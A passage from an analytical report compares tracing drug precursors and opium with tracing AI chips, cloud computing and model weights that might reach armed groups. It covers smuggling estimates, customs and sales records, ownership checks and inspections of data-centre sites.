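A bigger problem is that PEN Online covers exports, while most known diversion of acetic anhydride now happens inside a country after a lawful purchase. The European Union's internal market creates a similar gap. In 2017, authorities blocked a shipment of 900,000 litres from Switzerland to Poland by objecting to it. According to the United Nations report on precursors for 2018, the Polish importer then seems to have bought acetic anhydride from lawful sellers elsewhere in the EU.

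The same report describes companies that registered as chemical traders and soon applied to export acetic anhydride to countries with little use for it. The names of some of these companies or their clients appeared on jerrycans that police had seized elsewhere. The companies kept their registrations because authorities could not prove that they had known what the chemical was for. In one suspected source country, the maximum penalty for breaking the precursor rules was less than $250, while a litre of acetic anhydride sold for $250 to $1,200 in Afghanistan in 2017.

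A more recent case suggests these weaknesses persist. In January 2026, police in several European countries moved against a network that supplied synthetic drug laboratories and seized 1,000 tonnes of chemicals. *Poland leads EU's biggest ever synthetic drugs bust* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that legally registered companies had imported the chemicals from China and India, officially for pharmaceutical use. Polish police had been investigating since 2022.

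Traffickers can also switch to other chemicals. In the year to November 2024, authorities shared reports of more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances, only 18 of them under international control. Some governments respond by controlling exports of ordinary goods to certain places. China has a special list for exports to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, and the version published by ChemRadar, a trade site, includes ethanol and sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). The American ban on supplying listed armed groups similarly restricts goods based on who receives them.

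A similar notice for AI servers would probably catch the crudest attempts at diversion. An official in the importing country could discover that the buyer doesn't exist, or that a company with four employees has ordered fifty servers. The notice would do much less to stop a company with a real data centre from later passing on one machine. No treaty requires governments to exchange such notices for chips, and a government that backs an armed group would be unlikely to object to a shipment meant for its proxy.

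The more useful lesson may be that investigators can use one seizure to prevent further deliveries. In January 2016, Pakistani authorities seized more than 20,000 litres of acetic anhydride. They traced it with officials in China, Tanzania and the United Arab Emirates, and found that it had been diverted in Tanzania. According to INCB, the investigators then identified the payments and prevented criminals from receiving another 130,000 litres, more than six times the amount seized. If an armed group is ever found with a server, investigators should look at everything else that the same intermediary ordered.

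### How the goods compare

Chips resemble acetic anhydride in some ways, but cloud computing and model access resemble it less. The table compares the features that matter most for tracing. Its entries for the AI goods describe the usual situation, and there are exceptions.

| | Opium | Acetic anhydride | AI chips | Rented computing | Model access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many thousands of farmers | Known chemical companies | A few designers and even fewer manufacturers | A few giant providers, many small ones | A few leading developers, many resellers | Dozens of developers, many people who adapt their models |
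| Physical bulk | Sacks to truckloads | Drums, jerrycans and tankers | About 130 kg for an eight-chip server | Nothing to ship | Nothing to ship | A file that fits on a portable drive |
| Individual identity | None, only a chemical profile | None, though containers have labels | Serial numbers | Account and billing records | Account and billing records | None, as every copy is the same |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | Yes | No, it lasts for years | Yes, by the hour | Yes, by the month or amount of text | No |
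| Can the user copy it? | No | No | No | No | No, but people can share a login | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does the supplier see it in use? | No | No | Rarely | Partly | Usually | No |
| Can the supplier cut it off? | Only by refusing the next sale | Only by refusing the next sale | Rarely, once sold | Yes | Yes | No |

A heroin refiner uses up his acetic anhydride and has to buy more. Each order gives investigators another chance to notice him, and several orders may reveal a pattern that one would not. The buyer of a server may never buy another, so investigators who miss the sale have to look for the machine itself or for what it needs to run. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, which takes a large generator and a lot of fuel where mains power is unreliable. But many lawful businesses run generators too, so looking for one would help only when investigators already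 suspected a particular building.

Model access has to be renewed, as a refiner's supplies do. Investigators tracing it have an advantage over those tracing drugs. A farmer who sells opium doesn't know what happens to it after it leaves the village, but a company that runs a model can often see what a customer typed, and it can close the account the same day. Cloud providers can also close accounts, though they usually see less of what their customers are doing.

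### Chemical profiles and serial numbers

Heroin has no serial number, so chemists have to trace it by its composition. Besides morphine, opium contains related substances such as codeine, papaverine and noscapine. Their proportions depend partly on the poppies and partly on how the refiner extracted the morphine. Some survive refining or turn into recognisable by-products, and solvents may also leave traces. A laboratory measures all of these and compares the results with samples of known origin. The US Drug Enforcement Administration has done this since the 1970s and sorts samples into broad regions such as Southwest Asia, which includes Afghanistan, and Southeast Asia, which includes Myanmar.

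Besides suggesting a region, profiles can link two seizures if they are so similar that the drugs probably came from the same batch. Profiling is harder when refiners copy one another. In the 2010s, American chemists had trouble telling some Mexican heroin from South American because Mexican producers had adopted South American methods. Location can also be misleading, because heroin from Asian poppies can be made in Europe. EUDA reports that Dutch authorities dismantled ten sites linked to heroin production in 2021.

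Profiling is often better at showing changes in production. INCB cites American tests of seized methamphetamine in which the share made by one method rose from 51% in the first half of 2016 to 71% a year later. Officials learned from this which chemicals to watch, though the tests identified no traffickers.

Tracing an AI chip to its region of origin is almost useless, because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, largely in Taiwan, and investigators already know roughly where a chip began. The serial number is much more useful because it identifies one server or circuit board, and the manufacturer can use it to look up the first buyer. That buyer may be a server maker or distributor that has sold thousands of similar machines, so investigators then need its records to find the next customer.

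A serial number therefore gives a definite starting point, but like a heroin profile, it doesn't identify the present owner. Unless the chip supports some form of location check, the number also won't help anyone find the machine until someone such as a customs officer, repair technician or soldier reads the label. Anyone who finds a server should photograph the numbers on the boards as well as the one on the case, because a previous owner may have moved parts between machines.

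### Why copying ends the chain

Serial numbers can't be used to trace open weights. The site that hosts a model may record the internet address that requested the file, but whoever downloaded it can copy it to a drive and pass it on, and each recipient can do the same. Recipients don't need an account, a shipment or a supplier, and they don't have to make repeat purchases to keep using the model. The download record, if it still exists, leads only to the original downloader, and thousands of students and programmers will have downloaded the same file.

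If soldiers find a copy of a model on a captured laptop, an analyst can still calculate the file's digital fingerprint and match it to a published model, often down to the exact version. This shows which model the group had but not who supplied it, because every unchanged copy has the same fingerprint. The match is more useful if someone adapted the model for the group. The same unusual version on two laptops probably came from a common source, much as two heroin samples with matching profiles may come from one batch. But seizing either laptop would not reduce the group's supply as long as one other copy remained.

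How much this matters depends on how good open models are, and they are close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A provider that closes a group's account may therefore deny it only a few months of progress, if the group can run an open model.

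An armed group often can't run the leading open models on the computers it already has, because they tend to need an eight-chip server or something slower and more improvised. Smaller models are less capable but much easier to run. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, designed for computers with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. That month, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single high-end gaming card caught up with the leading models within about a year. If that is still roughly true, a group with a good gaming computer could have something like the best AI of late 2025. However, small models often do better on standard tests than in real work, so the practical gap is probably wider.

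A small model may be enough for translation, propaganda or routine planning, and the chain then ends with the copy. A group that needs a leading model but has no powerful server could pay a company that hosts open models, but it would then have a supplier again, and that supplier could close its account.

### Are weapons a better comparison?

Someone could fairly object that an investigator should learn from arms tracing instead of the drug trade. Weapons come from lawful manufacturers, have serial numbers, last for years and go to armed groups that use them. The same would be true of AI chips, but much of it isn't true of acetic anhydride.

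Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, has published detailed accounts of how it traces weapons. Its teams go to war zones and examine weapons that local forces have captured or found. They photograph the markings and packaging, and record where and when the forces got each weapon and who had it before. They then ask the manufacturer or the exporting government who bought that weapon, and ask each buyer in turn the same question until someone can't or won't account for it. The diversion probably happened at some point after the last owner who could account for the weapon.

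This has worked even when a state supplied the weapons. *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) describes more than 40,000 items that the organisation's teams documented in Iraq and Syria over about three years. One was an anti-tank missile made in the European Union. The manufacturer sold it to the United States, it went from there to a party in the Syrian war, and it reached Islamic State in Iraq within two months of leaving the factory. Finding out whether a government's proxy had passed on a server would require this kind of evidence.

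The organisation has also traced ordinary commercial goods, which may be more like computers. *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) examined more than 700 parts and materials from the group's bombs and linked them to 51 companies in 20 countries. Many were cheap and needed no export licence. The trail was often weakest at small traders near the conflict, who may not have known whom they were supplying. A single server from a computer shop could easily become untraceable at the same point.

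For chips, then, the objection is mostly right, and arms tracing is the better model once someone has captured a chip. But no captured chip has come to light so far, and the precursor trade is a better guide to what officials can do before then, while a lawful seller still has the goods. Rented computing and model access leave nothing like a weapon to capture, though a fighter's phone might contain an account name or a billing email. An investigator could take that to the provider, much as Conflict Armament Research takes a serial number to a manufacturer.

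Arms tracers also have better records. In a 2005 UN agreement, governments undertook to ensure that manufacturers' records of small arms are kept for at least 30 years, and to keep other records for at least 20. American export rules generally require companies to keep records for only five years. Someone who finds a server in the field should therefore contact the manufacturer immediately and ask every reseller involved to preserve its files, because the original sale may be several years old.

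## Estimating how much is diverted

An investigator looking for one diverted server may first ask how many are being diverted. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has worked on the equivalent question for opium for decades, and researchers have recently tried to answer it for AI chips smuggled to China. Both take something they can observe, such as poppy fields in a satellite image or sales alleged in an indictment, and multiply it by assumptions about what they can't. This method works reasonably well for estimating the size of a whole trade, but much less well for estimating what one armed group earns or buys.

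### From poppy fields to dollars

To value a harvest, UNODC needs the area under poppy, the amount of opium per hectare and the price. In Myanmar, its analysts study detailed satellite images of sample locations, mark the fields that look like poppy and scale up the result. Fieldworkers count and measure the poppy capsules in small plots, since bigger capsules generally give more opium. They collect prices during the same survey.

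According to UNODC's *Myanmar Opium Survey 2025* (2025), farmers grew poppy on 53,100 hectares that season and harvested an average of 19.2 kilograms of opium per hectare. Multiplying the two gives about 1,020 tonnes, while UNODC calculates the harvest region by region and gets about 1,010 tonnes. At the average farmgate price of $365 a kilogram for dry opium, the harvest was worth about $369 million, within UNODC's range of $300 million to $487 million.

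That range is probably too narrow. UNODC estimates the harvest at between 822 and 1,340 tonnes, which at $365 a kilogram gives $300 million to $489 million, almost exactly the published range. The range therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the size of the harvest but not about the price. But UNODC collected prices only in Shan and Kachin states, and prices in North Shan fell sharply while the national average rose by 11%.

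The yield is uncertain too. The fieldworkers' sample was partly opportunistic, so UNODC averaged the measurements from 2023, 2024 and 2025 to keep it from biasing the result. It had no yield measurements from the smaller growing areas and used the national average there. Averaging reduces the effect of an unusual result, but it also hides sudden changes. The 2025 measurements lowered the three-year average by 13%, so the yield that year was probably well below 19.2 kilograms.

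Even the direction of change is less certain than UNODC's press release suggests. UNODC announced that cultivation rose 17% in 2025 to a ten-year peak, but its 95% confidence interval for 2024 ran from 30,900 to 73,700 hectares, which easily includes the 2025 figure. The increase may well be real, since cultivation rose in every region that UNODC measured in both years, but the survey can't establish its size very precisely.

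### The 2026 harvest in Afghanistan

Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026) reports that UNODC had no 2026 figures for Myanmar by late October. UNODC published a new Afghan survey on 29 October. Bjelica reports that Afghan farmers grew poppy on more than 43,000 hectares, four times as much land as in 2025, and produced just under 1,500 tonnes of opium. They used less land than farmers in Myanmar did in 2025 but produced about 50% more opium, because Afghan fields had a higher yield, at around 35 kilograms a hectare.

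Afghan Paper's *تولید تریاک در افغانستان پنج برابر بیشتر شده است* (2026), a Persian-language summary of the survey, puts the income from selling the harvest to traders at about $525 million, or $350 a kilogram. Multiplying the harvest by the average price of about $500 a kilogram gives $750 million, which overstates the value of the crop by more than 40%. One likely reason for the gap is that three-quarters of the poppy grew in the northeast, where opium is cheaper than in the southwest. The $500 figure may also be what traders charge, since IntelliNews' *Afghanistan’s heroin boom years ended with US military exit, UN report shows* quotes UNODC's 2025 price as a trader-level price.

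Farmers are also making poppy fields harder to see. According to Global Issues, they plant small plots inside cereal fields and walled compounds, and stagger the planting so that the poppies don't all flower together. Afghan Paper reports that farmers in Helmand concealed more than 90% of the poppy fields. If analysts missed some of these plots, the real area is larger than the estimate. The Taliban's interior ministry, however, rejects UNODC's figures and says that cultivation is down to almost zero, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). The ministry has an obvious interest in a low number, and the Taliban's claim to have destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy this year implies that farmers planted a lot of it.

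Even a good estimate of the harvest does not show how much opium was traded that year. Traffickers appear to have sold partly from stockpiles since the Taliban's ban, so they may have moved far more opium in 2025 than the 300 tonnes farmers produced. They may also have switched to synthetic drugs, which UNODC has suggested are becoming the new business model for organised crime groups in the region. Satellite surveys of poppy fields cannot detect methamphetamine production.

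### How much of this reaches an armed group?

If armed groups in Myanmar took 10% of the 2025 farmgate value, they would have earned about $37 million, but the 10% is purely an assumption. At 2.5%, the rate Mansfield found for the levy on farmers in southwestern Afghanistan, they would have earned about $9 million. UNODC values the entire opiate economy, including heroin exports, at $641 million to $1.05 billion, and 10% of that would be $64 million to $105 million. These estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and better satellite images would not narrow the range.

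Several groups, including militias allied with the army, would also share the money. UNODC warns that its figures don't subtract costs such as chemicals, transport, labour and bribes. Some of the bribes and protection money would go to armed groups, but the survey doesn't measure those payments.

Outsiders also struggled to estimate the Taliban's drug income. UN officials put it at more than $400 million for 2018 and 2019, and American officials said drugs supplied up to 60% of the movement's revenue. Mansfield argues in *A Taxing Narrative* that such estimates depend on treating the Taliban's levies as a uniform 10% tax on the price of drugs. By 2021 he thought the Taliban could have made at most about $40 million a year from opium.

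His main argument is that a 10% levy would have cost refiners more than three times their profit of about $45 a kilogram. The charges he recorded in early 2021 come to less than 0.4% of the price of heroin base. If those charges were typical, an analyst who assumed 10% would overstate the Taliban's income at this stage by a factor of more than 25.

The $45 was what remained at market prices after the refiner's costs, so it would already reflect a 10% tax passed on through higher prices or lower payments to farmers for their opium. If refiners were paying a heavy levy, Mansfield must have missed a very large cost. He could have missed it at one refinery, but that becomes less likely when people at different points in the trade describe similar charges.

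Mansfield therefore makes a strong case against the 10% rate, but his own total is less certain because he knows only roughly what quantities passed each collector. An estimate based on any percentage of the opium price would also leave out support in kind, such as pickup trucks, which Azizi and Gundur count alongside taxes in their review of expert views.

The dispute matters less for judging whether an armed group could afford AI hardware, because better estimates of opium income would hardly change the answer. At $227,000 per server, the price in the alleged order that Gerut described, even $9 million would buy about 40 servers. A group that received only a tenth of that money could buy three or four if it spent nearly all of it.

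### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Smuggled chips can't be photographed the way poppy fields can, but they have to leave the lawful supply chain somewhere and be delivered to someone in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore makes one estimate from reported diversions and another from the resale market in China. Both are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

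For the diversion estimate, the researchers listed cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts they knew had failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s because many are newer and faster than the H100. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the list, one involving servers made by Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Because the allegations are mostly unproven, the researchers assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers had gone to China, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case.

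Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for inaccurate reporting, typically by about a fifth, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered diversions. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number is between 180,000 and 1.6 million, if the assumptions are sound.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sold in a year, then adds an amount for buyers who arranged their own imports. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number and spoke to 11. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one vendor described orders of 200 to 300, and another described a single order of 2,000.

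A rough estimate for 2024 starts from the researchers' assumption that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because the ranges are so lopsided, a sensible midpoint for each is the square root of the lowest value times the highest. This gives about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, the total would be about 146,000. Using the lowest or highest values instead, the sellers would have moved anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. The full model allows sellers to differ from one another and includes a surge in 2025, when the United States temporarily restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Its median estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

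To combine the two, the researchers ran each calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to diversion. Their median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

The combined interval is narrower than the resale interval, and its lower end is higher than that of the diversion interval. Averaging narrows an interval most when the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but these errors may be related. Five of the reported cases are in both lists, and the large Supermicro case may involve some of the same servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China. The combined interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty somewhat. The total also leaves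 out Chinese customers who rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal when the researchers made the estimate.

### Do other estimates agree?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

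| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
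| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Over the two years, the estimates of the number of chips differ by about a quarter, but the estimates of computing power differ by almost half. Most of the additional difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each of which counts as more than two H100s. This matters to anyone using such figures to look for particular machines, because an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, not a physical chip with a serial number.

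The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, and the Epoch researchers used its method and most of its ranges for their resale calculation. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how many chips a typical seller handled, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. The diversion cases are the best independent check, but an estimate based on them depends mostly on how many cases nobody has found.

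### Why the detection rate matters so much

The detection rate is the share of a hidden flow that authorities or reporters discover. If they have found 100 chips and the rate is 25%, there were 400 in total. The table below applies this calculation to the reported chip diversions. It simplifies Epoch AI's model, which draws a range of values for each input. The middle column is based on every allegation being true. The last column uses a rough discount similar to the researchers', with the middle of their range for each of the two largest cases and a further 20% off for inaccurate reporting. That leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

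| Assumed detection rate | Total if all 282,000 alleged are real | Total after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is close to the published diversion range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate could therefore account for nearly all the width of that range. Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle value and 10% to 80% as its 90% interval, although a note to the same work gives the upper bound as 60%. The researchers say the evidence doesn't let them choose between the extremes with confidence.

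They assume that investigators detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades. Their middle value for the detection rate draws on estimates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which they think resemble chip smuggling more than drug trafficking does. They also point out that detecting a shipment is easier than intercepting it. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler may also learn about earlier shipments.

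In Myanmar, by contrast, authorities would have seized about 1.8 tonnes of heroin in 2025 at the rate up to late October, while UNODC estimates that between 71 and 122 tonnes reached illicit markets at home and abroad. That would be about 1.5% to 2.5% of the combined total. This share isn't a fair measure of how much the police knew about, but it helps explain why someone who used drug seizures as a guide would expect far more undetected chip smuggling.

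The argument for a higher rate is plausible for a company that sells thousands of servers over several months. It is much weaker for an intermediary who only ever buys one server for an armed group, because there may be no earlier deals to discover. The rate is also a share of computing power, which two enormous cases dominate, so investigators could find a quarter of all smuggled computing power and still miss nearly every small sale.

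No public case of controlled AI chips reaching an armed group is known, so dividing the number of known cases by a detection rate gives zero, whatever the rate. But we can still estimate how likely it is that a given number of purchases would all stay hidden. If each purchase has a chance *p* of coming to light, independently of the others, the chance that *n* purchases all stay hidden is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 25%, ten purchases would all stay hidden only about 6% of the time, so the lack of known cases would be fairly good evidence that there had not been ten. If *p* is 2%, close to the heroin seizure rate in Myanmar, ten would all stay hidden 82% of the time, and it would take about 150 purchases to make the lack of known cases as unlikely as in the first example. Nobody knows which rate is more accurate for armed groups, but 2% seems the safer assumption for single servers.

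### One server in a total of 660,000

No plausible purchase by an armed group would make a visible difference to Epoch AI's median estimate of 663,000 H100-equivalents. A server with eight H100s is about 0.001% of that figure, and a hundred such servers, far more than an armed group is likely to need, would be about 0.12%. The estimate's 90% interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or about 164,000 servers.

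The server might not belong in the total anyway. The researchers counted chips that went to China, so their estimate would leave out a machine diverted to Mali or Afghanistan unless it had passed through China first. A similar estimate for another country would also be too coarse to reveal one server if businesses there imported thousands of chips. If they imported hardly any, one server could stand out, but an official would notice it in the individual customs records before it showed up in a national estimate.

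Small sales sometimes come to light. Epoch AI's list includes cases involving a student with six chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. These cases are on the list because of reporting on individual deals, and someone looking for a single server would also have to examine individual deals.

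## Tracing AI chips through sellers, brokers and transit countries

When AI servers are sold, the manufacturer has a record of what it built and whom it billed, a customs office has a declaration, and a company registry lists the buyer's directors. It makes sense to trace the servers from the sale to the building where they are supposed to be, because each record supplies a name or number that helps to find the next. Nearly all the practical experience with such tracing comes from chips bound for China, where buyers want far more of them than an armed group would.

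### Sales records and serial numbers

A seller's records normally give a chip's serial number, the customer, the date and the delivery address, but no single seller has the chip's whole history. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it. Repair requests can be more useful than records of the original sale, because whoever sends in a broken board must have had it recently.

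In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Records of direct sales alone would have left out the Nvidia chips in any servers that Megaspeed bought from other manufacturers.

Sales records are only as reliable as the people who keep them. In the largest smuggling case so far, American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, had pleaded not guilty by May 2026, according to Gerut. If the allegations are true, an investigator who asked the company's leadership where the servers had gone might have been asking one of the people responsible. Investigators therefore have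 reason to get the same information from someone outside the company, such as the freight carrier or the chip supplier. Unlike invoices, private messages can also show what people intended, and encrypted texts are central to Gerut's account of chip smuggling.

An honest seller's records may still name a front company as the buyer. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged four people over exports that allegedly included 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which went to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, according to prosecutors, had never been involved in a property deal. A real estate business would also have no obvious use for hundreds of data-centre chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends that exporters check a customer's stated use for the chips against corporate records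 and other public information about its business.

That comparison is less useful when the buyer could plausibly need some of what it ordered. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies use AI chips, so the size of the order would have been more suspicious than the fact that a drug company placed it.

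Records kept by the final buyer can reveal a purchase that no seller reported. A September study by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, describes three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: universities and research institutes buy them, traders move them through Southeast Asia, and companies with obscure owners import them. C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a contract worth millions of dollars.

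An earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract that included four A100s. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when the analysts checked in June 2026. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800 data-centre chips and ten gaming cards, but had not yet awarded a contract. Tenders and contracts show what buyers wanted and suppliers promised, but they don't prove delivery. C4ADS thinks its numbers almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. That is probably right, though some of the chips it counted may never have arrived.

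Tax records come closer to proving a sale. Chinese tax invoices list 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers that Sharetronic sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices do not show where Sharetronic got the servers or exactly which chips were in them. To find out where the servers were diverted, an investigator would need to get their serial numbers and take them to the manufacturers.

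### Customs declarations

Anyone who lawfully moves a server across a border normally has to declare it. The declaration lists the sender, recipient, customs code, value and date, and describes the goods. Customs authorities hold the originals, but private researchers can search shipment records that commercial firms sell from some countries.

C4ADS used such records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. Customs records can therefore reveal deals as small as an armed group might make.

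Some shipments were smaller still. AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group of open-source investigators, identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips worth $642,060 in all, bound for two Chinese companies. One route ran through a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam, to a firm with a similar name in Suzhou, China. Trade data showed A100s reaching Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and searched trade data for likely suppliers. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers marked as containing restricted chips and then ship out similar hardware.

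These searches of customs descriptions depend on truthful descriptions of the goods. They could miss shipments like those in Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation into chips smuggled from the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025.

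The Justice Department charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The Wire China reported in March 2026 that both had pleaded not guilty. The network allegedly sought around 7,000 chips. The complaint against Gong alleges that workers put a fake company's name on the chips and that the export papers listed them as generic computer parts. A search for "H100" in the customs data would have missed any shipment described that way. An officer who opened a box and compared the boards with the declaration could have seen the mismatch immediately.

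Detaining a shipment can produce evidence, because someone usually has to ask for it back. The government alleges that Yuan led discussions about what his company should say to get detained equipment released. Investigators can check the customer's name, address or stated use in each such explanation.

Officials can also let a suspicious shipment continue and watch where it goes. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can follow goods across a border where nobody files a declaration, but officials have to suspect the shipment before it leaves.

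### When two countries' trade figures disagree

Customs data can also reveal missing trade without identifying individual shipments. The exports one country records to another should roughly match the imports the other records from it. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

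The reasoning is plausible because smugglers have more reason to lie about the export than the import. An exporter who admits that an AI server is going to China risks trouble under American rules, which Chinese customs does not enforce. The export may therefore be missing from the records or wrongly described, even when the import is recorded accurately.

The two figures can also differ for innocent reasons. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out, but this could explain only a small part of such a large gap. The customs category for servers also includes ordinary ones without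 AI chips. The gap is a good reason to look closely at server traders in Malaysia, but it can't show which of them broke the law, and a single server bound for an armed group would be far too small to notice in it.

### Who owns the buyer

The customs record gives an investigator the recipient's name, and a company registry can show the company's directors, shareholders, founding date and stated business. The investigator is looking for the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the company, even if someone else is named on paper. How much more the investigator can learn depends on the country. In Singapore, anyone can buy a company's profile, but only public agencies can search the central register of the people who control companies.

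Avellar describes commercial platforms that search corporate filings for links between a customer and restricted companies. Exporters can use them before a sale, but they still need to monitor buyers afterward, since an acceptable buyer can get a new owner or resell the goods.

C4ADS examined the ownership of Megaspeed and found a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China. Many companies in Singapore have Chinese investors, so such ties would not prove that chips went to China. They could still make a sale unlawful, because the American licence requirement depends partly on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Ownership records may therefore reveal a violation even when every chip is where the buyer said it would be.

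On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes this as barring Megaspeed from getting American chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that officials cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say any had happened.

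The list is a good source of names to search for. Two of the Megaspeed companies share the alias 7Road International, so shipments to either could appear in customs data under that name. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews, although its name doesn't show this.

### Counting what is at the site

If the paperwork shows that a company received 100 servers, an inspector can count them. The company has an inventory, the data-centre operator has records of who brought in equipment, and the machines have serial numbers. The inspector should compare the serial numbers on the boards with the sales records and switch on at least a sample of the servers. If the company has several sites, inspectors would ideally visit them at the same time to avoid counting the same machine twice.

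Megaspeed is the best-known case of a company that apparently imported more chips than its known sites held. According to Thairath Online, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia products, including around 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI reports that the known sites held tens of thousands fewer. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling allows for up to 50,000 diverted chips in this case, which would leave about 86,000 accounted for.

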